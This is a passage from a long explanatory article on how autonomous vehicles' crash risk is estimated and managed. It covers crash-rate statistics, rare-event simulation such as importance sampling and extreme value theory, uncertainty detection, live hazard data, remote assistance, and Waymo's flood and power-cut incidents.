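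Deaths also sharply reduce the confidence that the method can guarantee. In the example, a death is a hundred times more likely per mile at the human rate than at the goal, so two deaths in 271.3 million miles reduce that confidence from 90% to below 2%. The drop means that the starting belief was far too optimistic for a count that includes crashes other people cause, not that Waymo's cars are probably as deadly as human drivers. Waymo's own research suggests the same. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, and the Waymo system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of crashes, which is a good result but far short of a hundredfold reduction.

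*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* also considers a record with 43 deaths, about as many as RAND's 5 billion miles would produce if the system were 20% safer than human drivers. In that case, conservative Bayesian inference needs 10 to 20 times more miles than the other methods. The paper defends the extra miles as necessary to avoid hidden optimism in the prior.

### A good average with a dangerous weakness

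An overall crash rate is an average weighted by miles, so a situation that makes up few of the miles hardly affects it. Suppose a fleet drives 270 million miles, and one mile in 10,000 involves a rare situation, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. For simplicity, assume human drivers have the same rate of serious crashes in those miles as in all the others.

| | Ordinary driving | Rare situation | All driving |
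|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet miles | 269.97 million | 27,000 | 270 million |
| Human serious crashes per million miles | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Fleet serious crashes per million miles | 0.005 | 10 | 0.006 |
| Fleet crashes expected | 1.35 | 0.27 | 1.62 |

The fleet's overall rate is 97% below the human rate, but in the rare situation the fleet is 48 times as dangerous as a human driver. There is a 76% chance that it has not yet had a serious crash there, so its record would probably not show the weakness. If the fleet moved somewhere the situation made up 1% of miles, its overall rate would rise about seventeenfold, to half the human rate.

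A passenger on an ordinary trip would be much safer with this fleet than with a human driver, despite the fleet's weakness around police officers. A regulator deciding whether the fleet may operate around officers would need a separate figure for that situation.

Waymo's breakdown by crash type shows a milder difference. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in collisions between vehicles at intersections (15 against 404), but 48% fewer in front-to-rear collisions (88 against 169). In head-on collisions with an airbag deployment, the difference of 9 against 13 was too small to rule out chance. Waymo did no worse than the benchmark in any of these categories, but they are broad, and it could do worse in a particular situation within one of them. The illegal school-bus passes that led to Waymo's first recall in this period caused no known collisions, so these figures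 would not include them.

A clean record in the rare situation is also weak evidence of safety, because the n in the 3/n bound includes only the miles driven in that situation. With no serious crashes in 27,000 miles, the rate could still be as high as 111 per million miles, more than 500 times the human rate. The fleet would need about 14 million miles in that situation without a serious crash to bring the bound down to the human rate. Collecting those miles through ordinary driving would take 143 billion miles in total, or nearly 700 years at 4 million miles a week.

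## Estimating rare crash risk with simulation and extreme value statistics

A fleet might need centuries of ordinary driving to show that it is safe in one rare situation, but engineers can create that situation in a simulator at any time and repeat the test for every new software release. To turn the results into a crash rate, they have to know how often that situation occurs on real roads, and they need a way to avoid simulating years of uneventful driving.

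The plainest method, Monte Carlo simulation, puts the driving system in simulated traffic that behaves as naturally as possible, runs it many times and counts the crashes. If each run has a probability p of ending in a crash, the number of runs required, as given in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, is roughly

runs = 1 / (p × e²)

where e is the acceptable standard error as a fraction of p. Estimating a one-in-a-million crash probability to within 10% therefore takes 1,000,000 × 100, or 100 million runs, about 100 of which would end in a crash. If each run lasts 20 seconds, that is 63 years of simulated driving. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the chance of a crash at any one moment on the road even lower, between one in a million and one in a billion.

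### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous behaviour more common in the simulator and then corrects for the exaggeration. Each crash counts in proportion to how likely that run would have been in natural traffic:

estimated crash probability = (1/n) × [sum of p(x)/q(x) over all runs that end in a crash]

Here x is everything that happens in a run, p(x) is its probability in natural traffic, q(x) is its probability in the altered simulation, and n is the number of runs. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the run's weight.

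Suppose that the driver ahead brakes hard in one run in 10,000, and that the car under test hits that vehicle in 1% of those runs. The true crash probability is one in a million. An engineer now makes the driver brake hard in half of all runs, so each of these runs has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 runs there will be about 10,000 hard stops and 100 crashes, which gives an estimate of

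100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = one in a million

The standard error is again about 10%, but the test took a five-thousandth of the runs.

This only works if the engineer has made the right behaviour more common. Suppose the car also has an unsuspected fault that causes a crash in one run in a million when nobody brakes hard. The true crash probability is then two in a million. Only 10,000 of the runs have no hard braking, so there is a 99% chance that the fault appears in none of them, and the estimate stays near one in a million with an apparent error of 10%. In the other 1% of tests, a single crash with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 100 in a million. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct when averaged over many repetitions of the whole test, but nearly every individual test gives about half the true risk.

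### Many vehicles and many moments

A busy road involves many more choices than whether one driver brakes. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios for every choice whose probability the engineers have changed, so the variation in weights between runs grows quickly as they change more choices.

For example, suppose a driver naturally slows down in one second out of ten, and the simulation raises this to one in five. Slowing down has a ratio of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, and not slowing down has a ratio of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. If this driver has no influence on the crash, the ratios average 1 but their squares average 1.0625, so each altered choice increases the number of runs needed by about 6%. Nine such drivers make 180 choices over 20 seconds, which would increase the number of runs by a factor of 1.0625^180, or about 55,000, more than canceling the 5,000-fold saving in the braking example.

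Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) avoid this in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* by altering as few choices as possible. They note that crashes involving only one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of American traffic deaths in 2018. Their simulator therefore changes the behaviour of only the vehicle that poses the greatest danger to the car under test, and only at critical moments. The other vehicles keep driving naturally, so their choices have a ratio of exactly 1 and add no noise.

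To find the critical moments, the simulator estimates how likely each possible manoeuvre is to cause a crash. It uses a stand-in for the car under test, called a surrogate model, because outsiders usually cannot see how the real software makes decisions. The stand-in may be wrong, so a later version of the method, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), mixes some natural behaviour into the altered behaviour. If a tenth of the mixture is natural, the ratio of a choice's natural probability to its probability in the mixture cannot exceed 10.

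### Dense reinforcement learning

Finding out which manoeuvres are dangerous is itself a rare-event problem, because a network that learns by driving the surrounding vehicles will almost never cause a crash. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and others addressed this with dense reinforcement learning, which trains the network only on critical moments.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea using a simpler version of the method. Training starts from positions that are already dangerous. The algorithm then removes every moment that could not lead to a crash and joins up the rest. A 20-second run updated ten times a second has 200 moments. If only five are critical, the algorithm traces a crash back through five moments instead of 200 to reach the manoeuvre that led to it.

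The 2023 tests used a real car on two Michigan tracks, one built like a city and the other like a highway, among virtual vehicles that the car's software treated as real. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports that the method can cut the miles needed for testing by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000, although its headline claims a factor of 1,000 for time and cost. The comparison is with ordinary testing in the same model of natural traffic, so it shows how quickly the method finds that model's crash rate, but not whether that rate matches the one on real roads.

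Yang and colleagues later found that the choice of stand-in can ruin the estimate. They simulated a car overtaking two others. When they built the altered traffic around a stand-in that drove more cautiously than the car under test, the estimate failed to converge on the true crash rate. The stand-in had avoided crashing in situations where the tested car crashed, so the simulator rarely created those situations. The unsuspected fault in the braking example causes the same problem.

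To fix this, they used three stand-ins with different driving styles and adjusted the weight of each as results came in. The table shows how many simulated tests each method needed to reach the same precision.

| Driving software tested | Natural traffic | Three stand-ins, counted equally | Three stand-ins, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard car-following model | 123 million | 4.5 million | 2.8 million |
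| The same model, recalibrated | 70 million | 1.9 million | 1.5 million |
| Reinforcement-learning driver | 157 million | 5.7 million | 3.7 million |

Adjusting the stand-ins made testing 43 to 46 times faster than with natural traffic. That is far less than a factor of 10,000, but the scenes and methods differ too much to conclude that the larger figure is wrong. The test was also easy for the stand-ins because the first car was identical to one of the three, and a company's own software would not have an identical stand-in.

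Until recently, researchers had tried learned importance sampling only on simple academic driving models like these. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* reports the first use on a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while perception errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Two search methods found failures where Monte Carlo testing found none. Engineers can use such failures to fix the truck, but estimating how often a failure would happen is much harder than finding one.

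### Reaching rare failures in stages

When engineers don't know in advance which behaviour is dangerous, they can approach it in steps. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, by Matthew O'Kelly and others, uses a technique called the cross-entropy method, with the shortest time-to-collision in each run as the measure of danger:

1. Run a few thousand simulations and record the shortest time-to-collision in each.
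2. Take the most dangerous 1% as a temporary target.
3. Shift the probabilities in the simulated traffic towards whatever made those runs dangerous.
4. Repeat until the temporary target is as severe as the event of interest.

O'Kelly and colleagues tested two driving systems among five other vehicles on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. They varied the vehicles' starting positions and speeds, and 404 parameters of the network that imitated human drivers. Their method learned to box in the test car and to make the vehicles behind it about 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation.

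For the rarest event, the cross-entropy method improved on plain simulation only if the runs used for learning are left out. A benchmark of 1.3 million plain runs put the probability at 12.4 in a million, with a standard error of 3.1. With 100,000 runs, the cross-entropy method gave 19.8 with an error of 8.9, compared with an error of 14.1 for plain simulation. But the paper's settings for the learning stage, 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, add another 500,000. Plain simulation with all 600,000 runs would have had an error of about 4.5, half that of the cross-entropy method. On the second driving system, which used camera images, learning took only 20,000 runs and the method did better than plain simulation. The number of learning runs therefore matters, unless engineers can reuse the altered traffic for later software releases.

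Multilevel splitting estimates the crash probability in stages. Suppose that one run in ten comes within three seconds of a collision, a tenth of those come within two seconds, and so on through six levels, the last of which is a crash. The crash probability is then 0.1 to the sixth power, or one in a million. At each level, the simulator makes many slightly altered copies of the runs that got that far and measures what share of them reach the next level. If the copies were independent, a 10% standard error on the final estimate would require about 5,400 runs per level, or about 32,000 in total, instead of 100 million. The real number is higher because copies of the same run resemble each other.

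Both staged methods need danger to build up gradually. If perception software fails to detect a pedestrian only in one particular light, the runs just short of that failure may look safe, leaving no intermediate levels for the methods to use. The measure of danger also affects which failures the search finds. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time-to-collision from the centre of the car, so sideswipes scored as more dangerous than head-on or rear-end crashes, and the search produced many sideswipes.

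### Extrapolating from near-misses

Extreme value theory can estimate crash rates from the near-misses that a fleet records on real roads, even if the fleet records no crashes. Near-misses are far more common than crashes, and *Simulating the Unseen* calculates that including them, along with simulations of how they could have ended, makes crash estimates less noisy.

An analyst first chooses a measure of closeness, such as the shortest time-to-collision in each encounter between two road users. The analyst uses one value per encounter because successive camera images of the same near-miss are not independent. The analyst then keeps only the encounters below a threshold, say 1.5 seconds. Let y be the threshold minus the shortest time-to-collision, so a shortest time of 1.1 seconds gives y = 0.4, and contact gives y = 1.5.

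A theorem from the 1970s states that, for a wide class of distributions, values beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution:

chance that a near-miss goes beyond y = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how quickly near-misses become rarer as they get closer to contact. The shape ξ describes how that rate changes as near-misses become more extreme. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). If ξ is positive, extreme cases are more common than exp(−y/σ) predicts, and if it is negative, there is a limit that no near-miss can pass.

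For example, suppose that a fleet records 1,000 near-misses in a million miles, and that the best fit has σ = 0.3 and ξ = −0.1. The chance that a near-miss ends in contact is

(1 − 0.1 × 1.5/0.3)^10 = 0.5^10 ≈ 0.001

which predicts about one crash per million miles. Measuring that rate by counting crashes, to within 10%, would take 100 million miles.

The saving comes at a price, because the prediction depends heavily on ξ. The table keeps σ at 0.3.

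| ξ | Predicted crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 |
| 0 | 6.7 |
| −0.1 | 1.0 |
| −0.15 | 0.1 |
| −0.2 | 0 |

With n near-misses, the standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n, which is 0.03 for 1,000 near-misses and 0.09 for 100. An error of 0.1 would not be unusual with 100 near-misses, and it could change the prediction from one crash per million miles to nearly seven or to none. In practice the analyst also fits σ, which partly offsets an error in ξ. A stricter near-miss threshold makes the formula more accurate but leaves fewer near-misses for fitting it.

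The predictions can be checked against recorded crashes. Waymo has had enough injury crashes to test a prediction for injury crashes overall, but too few serious ones to test a prediction for serious crashes. Time-to-collision does not indicate severity in any case, because it reaches zero in both a gentle bump and a fatal impact.

More fundamentally, crashes may not arise in the same way as near-misses. Suppose all 1,000 near-misses happened because the car saw a hazard and braked late, and such encounters never end in contact. Suppose also that the perception software misses a pedestrian entirely once per million miles. Until the first such crash, the near-misses show no sign of this fault, and the fitted curve can predict a crash rate of zero. Extrapolation is more convincing when a near-miss becomes a crash by getting slightly worse, as when a car follows too closely. Extrapolating from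 near-misses would also miss most of Waymo's illegal school-bus passes, because the car may never have been on course to hit anyone.

### Where the natural probabilities come from

Importance sampling corrects for engineers deliberately making dangerous events more frequent in simulation, but not for a wrong assumption about how often those events occur in natural traffic. In the earlier example, if drivers brake hard in one run in 1,000 instead of the assumed one in 10,000, the true crash probability is ten times the estimate. More runs would reduce the estimate's random error without correcting this bias. *TeraSim* (2025) points out that a set of hand-picked dangerous scenes cannot provide a crash rate either.

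The probabilities have to come from recorded driving, so simulation is also limited by the shortage of data on rare events. Feng and colleagues built their traffic model from two Michigan studies, one of which had recorded nearly 35 million miles. After selecting highway driving at 20 to 40 metres per second in daylight on dry roads, they had about 14,000 lane changes. A manoeuvre that occurs once in 100,000 lane changes would have an 87% chance of being absent from that sample.

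Simulation can still get more out of a record than counting crashes does. Suppose a crash requires two events to coincide, each with a probability of one in 1,000. If they are independent, a record of a million encounters contains about 1,000 examples of each but only about one of both. A simulator can then combine the two well-measured probabilities to estimate the rate of the combination accurately. If the events share a cause, such as debris that makes two drivers swerve at once, that estimate could be far too low. If one in ten occurrences of the first event also involved the second, the combination would be 100 times as common as the simulator assumes. In Feng and colleagues' model, each driver reacts to the surrounding traffic but chooses the next move independently of the other drivers.

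Any behaviour outside the model has zero probability in the simulation. The drivers in that simulation brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, about half of what a car can manage on a dry road, so the car under test never encounters a full emergency stop by another driver. The simulation also has no rain or darkness. Importance sampling cannot correct these omissions, because it can only reweight events that the simulator can produce.

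*Dash2Sim*, which tested planners in reconstructed roadworks, shows how much a simulator's rules matter. Ghosh and colleagues scored the planners twice, first counting only the lanes along the human driver's route as drivable, then counting every mapped lane. The best planner left the drivable area in 17.8% of scenes under the first rule but only 1.2% under the second. Some of the extra failures under the stricter rule may have been acceptable alternative routes. Even so, a simulator that did not model lane closures would miss most of a weakness that later got Waymo's cars banned from Californian freeways.

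Developers check these simulators against real traffic. In 2021 Feng and colleagues simulated about 20,000 kilometres of driving and found that the speeds and gaps between vehicles were very similar to those in recorded traffic. This is weak evidence that the simulator reproduces crashes accurately, since rare behaviour hardly affects the overall distribution of speeds. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* reports stronger evidence: its simulated traffic produced realistic crash rates and a realistic mix of crash types. This supports using the simulation for ordinary human driving. But people may behave differently around a driverless car, and O'Kelly and colleagues note that highway traffic datasets provide no information about that.

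Simulators that generate camera images have further weaknesses. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) surveys simulators that learn to predict how a scene will develop, and describes errors that build up over long sequences. Zeng and Dong also warn that more realistic images do not necessarily lead to safer driving. A driving system may therefore fail in such a simulator because of errors in the images, or succeed there without being safe on the road.

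### How companies and regulators use the estimates

Kodiak, an American self-driving truck company, combines simulation with probabilistic risk assessment, a method long used in aerospace and nuclear power. Smith explains in *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns*, published by the company, that Kodiak divides driving into scenarios and estimates how often a truck meets each one, how likely a collision then is, and how severe the collision would be. Kodiak compares the resulting collision rates with those of human drivers. The risk estimate stays high where Kodiak has little evidence, which gives engineers a reason to collect more.

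A second tool feeds realistic errors into the truck's software in simulation and searches for those that lead to a collision. It found that the perception software could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles, a fault the trucks had not yet shown on the road. Smith estimates that finding it by driving would have taken tens of thousands of miles. Avoiding that much driving is useful for a small fleet, but the fault is not a very rare event, because a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would encounter it many times a week. The account gives no collision rates, so outsiders cannot compare the predictions with what happens later.

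Independent testing is less developed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, find that no systematic programme of third-party testing exists for automated vehicles and that companies disclose little about their own methods. They propose a programme of two tests. The first, a competency test modelled on the human driving test, tests the car in known situations, such as following another vehicle or being cut off, at several levels of difficulty. The second uses importance sampling to estimate the overall crash rate and look for unknown failures. Neither needs access to the car's internal software, so an outside body could run both. The trial in Part II of the study used an open-source driving system, not a commercial robotaxi.

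Liu and colleagues justify the competency test with a finding that more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They think this contradicts the belief that testing should focus on rare cases. The finding is a good reason to test ordinary driving thoroughly, but it does not show that unusual conditions are safe. If unusual conditions made up 1% of the miles and 10% of the crashes, their crash rate per mile would be about eleven times that of other driving.

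Regulators have so far relied mainly on events that have already happened, such as Waymo cars passing school buses and entering closed freeway lanes. To act earlier, a regulator could ask a company to submit its predicted crash rate for each type of situation before deployment, along with the traffic model behind it, and then compare the predictions with the fleet's first few million miles. Data on common crashes would show fairly soon whether the model was sound for ordinary traffic, but the predictions for the rarest crashes would remain untested for years.

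## Recognising an unfamiliar situation on the road: uncertainty estimates and live data

Vehicles will encounter some hazards that no company has recorded or simulated. A vehicle can still get through many of them if its software detects that the situation is unfamiliar, slows down or stops in time, and obtains the missing information from a data feed or a person. It can then handle a flooded underpass without having the right response in advance, as long as it reliably detects that its usual response may be wrong.

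Koopman calls knowing when to request help a huge technical challenge for a driving system, because machine-learned models tend to be overconfident on edge cases. One reason is that many of them assign probabilities that must add up to 100% across a fixed set of classes. If a model's only classes are pedestrians, vehicles and signs, and an unfamiliar object looks slightly like a sign and nothing like the other two, the model may label it a sign with 97% probability.

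### Disagreement between models

A pedestrian waiting at a kerb may or may not cross, and no amount of data will remove that uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty, by contrast, comes from a lack of data or knowledge, so training the model on more of the right examples would reduce it. A planner can deal with randomness by leaving more room, but when epistemic uncertainty is high, the prediction itself may be worthless.

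The standard way to estimate it is an ensemble, which is several copies of a model that engineers train from different random starting points and often on different samples of the data. Where examples are plentiful, training pushes all the copies towards the same answer. Where there are none, nothing holds the answers together, and they tend to spread out. If each copy predicts a value and a margin of error, the two kinds of uncertainty add up:

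total variance = (average of the copies' own variances) + (variance of their predictions)

Suppose five copies of a model predict how far a pedestrian will walk in the next four seconds, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre. In a familiar scene they predict 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1 metres. Their disagreement adds only 0.004 to the variance, so the total standard deviation stays at about 1 metre. In an unfamiliar scene they predict 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 metres. Their disagreement adds 8 to the variance, for a total of 9 and a standard deviation of 3 metres. The average prediction is 5 metres in both scenes, so a single model could have given the same answer in each.

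The copies can also agree and all be wrong, because they learned from the same data. This happened in the hurricane experiment by Sun and colleagues, where all five copies of the weather model trained without strong cyclones underestimated Hurricane Lee. An oil patch could cause the same problem in a driving ensemble. Every copy has learned that dry roads give good grip, so they would probably all predict a normal stopping distance.

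### Out-of-distribution detectors

A more direct method measures how far a scene lies from the training data. A neural network first reduces each camera image to a list of numbers that summarises its content. The detector then compares the list for a new scene with those for the training scenes and raises an alarm if even the nearest ones are too far away. Engineers usually set this distance threshold by deciding how many ordinary scenes may trigger a false alarm.

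A detector of unfamiliar scenes should work well for a flooded road if the fleet has recorded only dry ones. It is much less suited to Koopman's hand-held stop sign, where every part of the scene is familiar. It may also flag a person carrying a disco ball, which is unfamiliar but harmless.

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the events it looks for are rare enough. Take a class of scenes that makes up 0.03% of driving, the share that Waymo's researchers kept as long-tail scenes, and a detector that catches 99% of them while raising a false alarm on 1% of everything else. In a million scenes:

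- 300 belong to the rare class, and the detector catches 297 of them
- 999,700 are ordinary, and the detector raises a false alarm on 9,997 of them

That is about 34 false alarms for each true one. Whether this matters depends on what the vehicle does next. Slowing by a few miles per hour 34 times for each real hazard would do little harm, but stopping and calling a person that often would be much more disruptive. With one check per mile, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have about 41,000 alarms a week, or four a minute. Real software checks a scene many times a second, so the number could be far higher unless engineers required an alarm to persist.

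The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.03% to give one false alarm for each true one. A stricter threshold can achieve that, but it also misses more real hazards. Adding a second detector with the same accuracy and requiring both to agree would leave 294 true alarms and 100 false ones if the two detectors' errors were independent. They probably wouldn't be, since both detectors would depend on the same cameras and much of the same training data.

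The detector's 99% sensitivity is also the least reliable number in the calculation, because engineers can measure it only on rare scenes already collected. It may be much lower for hazards missing from that collection.

### Error ranges with guaranteed average coverage

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a range that contains the true answer with a chosen probability. For the pedestrian's position, it works like this:

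1. Run the model on 9,999 recorded scenes that it did not train on, and measure how far each prediction was from the person's real position.
2. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the 9,990th. Say it is 3 metres.
3. Draw a circle with a radius of 3 metres around each new prediction, and have the planner keep out of it.

If the new scene comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, the model's error on it is equally likely to take any of the 10,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 99.9% chance of being among the smallest 9,990. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, because a bad model gets a larger circle.

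But 99.9% is an average over all driving, so it permits ten misses in 10,000 scenes. If scenes with somebody lying in the road make up 0.03% of driving, they account for only three of the 10,000. The circle could miss the pedestrian in all three, and a company could still truthfully report that its ranges met the target, as long as they covered 99.93% of ordinary scenes.

Engineers can calibrate a separate range for a rare class, but a 99.9% range requires at least 999 examples of it. For a class that makes up 0.03% of driving, that means recording about 3.3 million scenes, and engineers must first have thought to define the class. If the fleet has never recorded a flood, there are no past errors from which to calibrate a range for floods. The guarantee also does not hold for out-of-distribution scenes, because it depends on new scenes coming from the same distribution as the old ones.

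An adaptive version tries to repair this by changing the permitted miss rate after every prediction, much as the electricity models corrected themselves during the French lockdown:

new permitted rate = old permitted rate + step × (target rate − result)

The result is 1 if the range missed the true position and 0 if it did not. Over a long enough period, the average miss rate approaches the target even if conditions change. The rule is awkward to use with a very low target. With a target of 0.1% and a step of 0.01, one miss pushes the permitted rate below zero, which requires an unlimited range, and it takes 899 good predictions to bring the rate back to zero. At ten predictions a second, the range would cover everywhere the car could drive for a minute and a half. With a step of 0.0001, the same miss only lowers the permitted rate from 0.1% to 0.09%. With either step, the range widens only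 after a miss, which is too late for a momentary event.

### Warnings from outside the vehicle

Live data can tell a vehicle about hazards that its own sensors can't yet detect. If a feed reports a certain share of hazards, each after some delay, and vehicles meet a hazard evenly over the time it lasts, then

share of encounters with a warning = coverage × (1 − delay / duration)

A feed that reports 80% of hazards, each half an hour late, would give a warning in 75% of encounters with an eight-hour lane closure but only 40% of encounters with a one-hour flood. It would give no warning of hazards that clear within half an hour.

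Weather warnings have the longest record in robotaxi services, but they can arrive too late or not at all. On 20 May 2026, heavy rain and blocked storm drains flooded streets across Atlanta. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, Waymo said that an empty car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory, and before the company's other triggers had taken effect. No weather service would forecast a flood from a broken water main, and Waymo did not answer when The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked how a car would respond to one (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026).

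One of the newspaper's journalists was riding in a Waymo car that got stuck in water three times that afternoon. The second time, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. The third time, under a bridge, it chose the right-hand lane, although the left-hand lane had less water and other cars were getting through it more easily. Those cars were probably the best available evidence of the water's depth, and observing them required no data feed.

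Waymo's flood suspensions that month covered six southern cities, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). A storm in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November shows the limits of this approach even when the forecast is good. Waymo said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Two cars still blocked traffic on flooded streets that day, one of them in the morning, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. The company paused the service at around 11 a.m. A forecast can show that a city will probably flood somewhere, but not at which junction. An operator acting on it must either take cars off hundreds of dry streets or accept that some cars will drive into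 flooded ones.

Live data should help most with planned closures, which last for hours and which road agencies can publish in advance. The first of Waymo's freeway incursions in April involved a planned work zone, so a feed could in principle have listed it. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for driverless services, requires companies to keep their maps up to date and to consider reliable public information "when appropriate". That wording sets no deadline and does not require any particular feed. A schedule also shows where a crew intended to work, which may differ from where the cones are. If a listed closure never happens, the car takes an unnecessary detour. But the feed could make things worse if software assumed that a road with no listed closure was open, so a missing entry should never override cones that the cameras can see.

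Reports from other vehicles can cover streets that no agency monitors, but only after one vehicle has encountered the hazard and identified it. If each car has a 50% chance of identifying a flooded dip, an average of two cars will drive up to it before the rest of the fleet gets a warning. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one will not report the closure. Roadside sensors, such as a water gauge in an underpass, do not depend on a car identifying the hazard first, but they cover only the places where they are installed.

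### Messages from emergency services

Police and fire departments can send driverless-car companies a message to keep their cars out of an area. Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies to certify that they will direct their fleets to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving such an emergency geofencing message. They must also certify that:

- staff who can see what the car is facing will answer a dedicated emergency phone line within 30 seconds
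- officials standing near a car can reach those staff within 30 seconds through a two-way voice device
- the staff can immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs

San Francisco's experience before the rule shows what the rule was meant to change. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a fire on the day of the December 2025 power cut, to which the city sent crews at 5:32 p.m. At 5:32 and 5:37, the city sent messages to avoid the area, but a Waymo car still blocked an emergency vehicle on its way to the fire. At 5:53, a dispatcher was still on hold with the company. In March 2026, a Waymo manager told the city's supervisors that he could not commit to connecting these messages to the cars' software, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

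The rule should help, because the first crew took four minutes to reach that fire and the fleet would now have its instructions after two. But the deadline covers only the company's instruction, so the cars could leave later. At 25 mph, a car covers more than three-quarters of a mile in two minutes, so one already nearby could still drive into the scene. The instruction also cannot clear a street if the car there cannot move.

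### Koopman's four conditions for remote assistance

When neither the software nor a data feed can determine what to do, a person is the remaining source of information. Koopman argues that robotaxis are not viable without remote assistants outside very restricted conditions, and that the assistants' work is safety-critical even if companies describe it as optional advice. He sets four conditions for remote assistance to be safe.

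**The software must recognise when to request help.** The Atlanta car that drove into water at normal speed apparently did not. Another example is the Waymo car that tried to pass a rolling roadblock in November. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan explains that in a rolling roadblock, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. He had never heard of the practice when he first encountered it, but he slowed down and stayed behind. Software that estimated its own uncertainty well could have done the same without knowing what a rolling roadblock was.

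**The assistant must understand the situation.** A live picture may not be enough, because it might not show a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile earlier, or whether a person lying on the ground tripped or was hit.

A remote assistant must have enough time and control to resolve an unfamiliar situation. Koopman estimates that just understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds or longer. San Francisco's deputy fire chief told supervisors that remote operators sometimes can't move a stalled car, so firefighters have to move it.

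The company must keep the assistants' mistakes rare, because a car that requests help when it cannot tell whether a light is red cannot check the answer. In January, for example, an assistant wrongly answered "No" and sent a Waymo car past a loading school bus.

Koopman thinks practically every incident in the news is a failure to meet one of these four conditions. But the conditions describe one car and one assistant, so a service could meet all four on a normal day and still fail when hundreds of cars need help at once. Koopman treats having enough staff for such a surge as a separate issue.

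The risk of having too few remote operators is easy to underestimate because shortages are rare while cars get into trouble independently. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles in March 2026. (The company declined to disclose the ratio at the hearing, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary by the county transport authority, SFCTA.) Suppose all 70 are on duty and each car needs help 1% of the time. On average 30 cars need help at any moment, with a standard deviation of about 5, so 70 operators would practically never be too few. But a single event that left another 40 cars needing help at once would use up all the spare capacity.

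### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened nearly a third of San Francisco, including many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, the software also sends a request to remote assistance to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages.

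This timeline combines the city's filing with one that Waymo (2026) made to the state's utilities commission.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo's cars begin to detect dark signals and cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation behind the power cut and have to move a Waymo car |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
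| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | The city sends out an ambulance, which a disabled Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. One car could make several stops, so the figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis given by KQED and SFCTA counts stops rather than cars. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and somebody had to fetch it after the rest, just over 60. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers moved, while the city documented at least four such incidents.

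The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, immobilised Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers, who were already handling about 40% more calls than usual, had to call Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of more than two and a half hours. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

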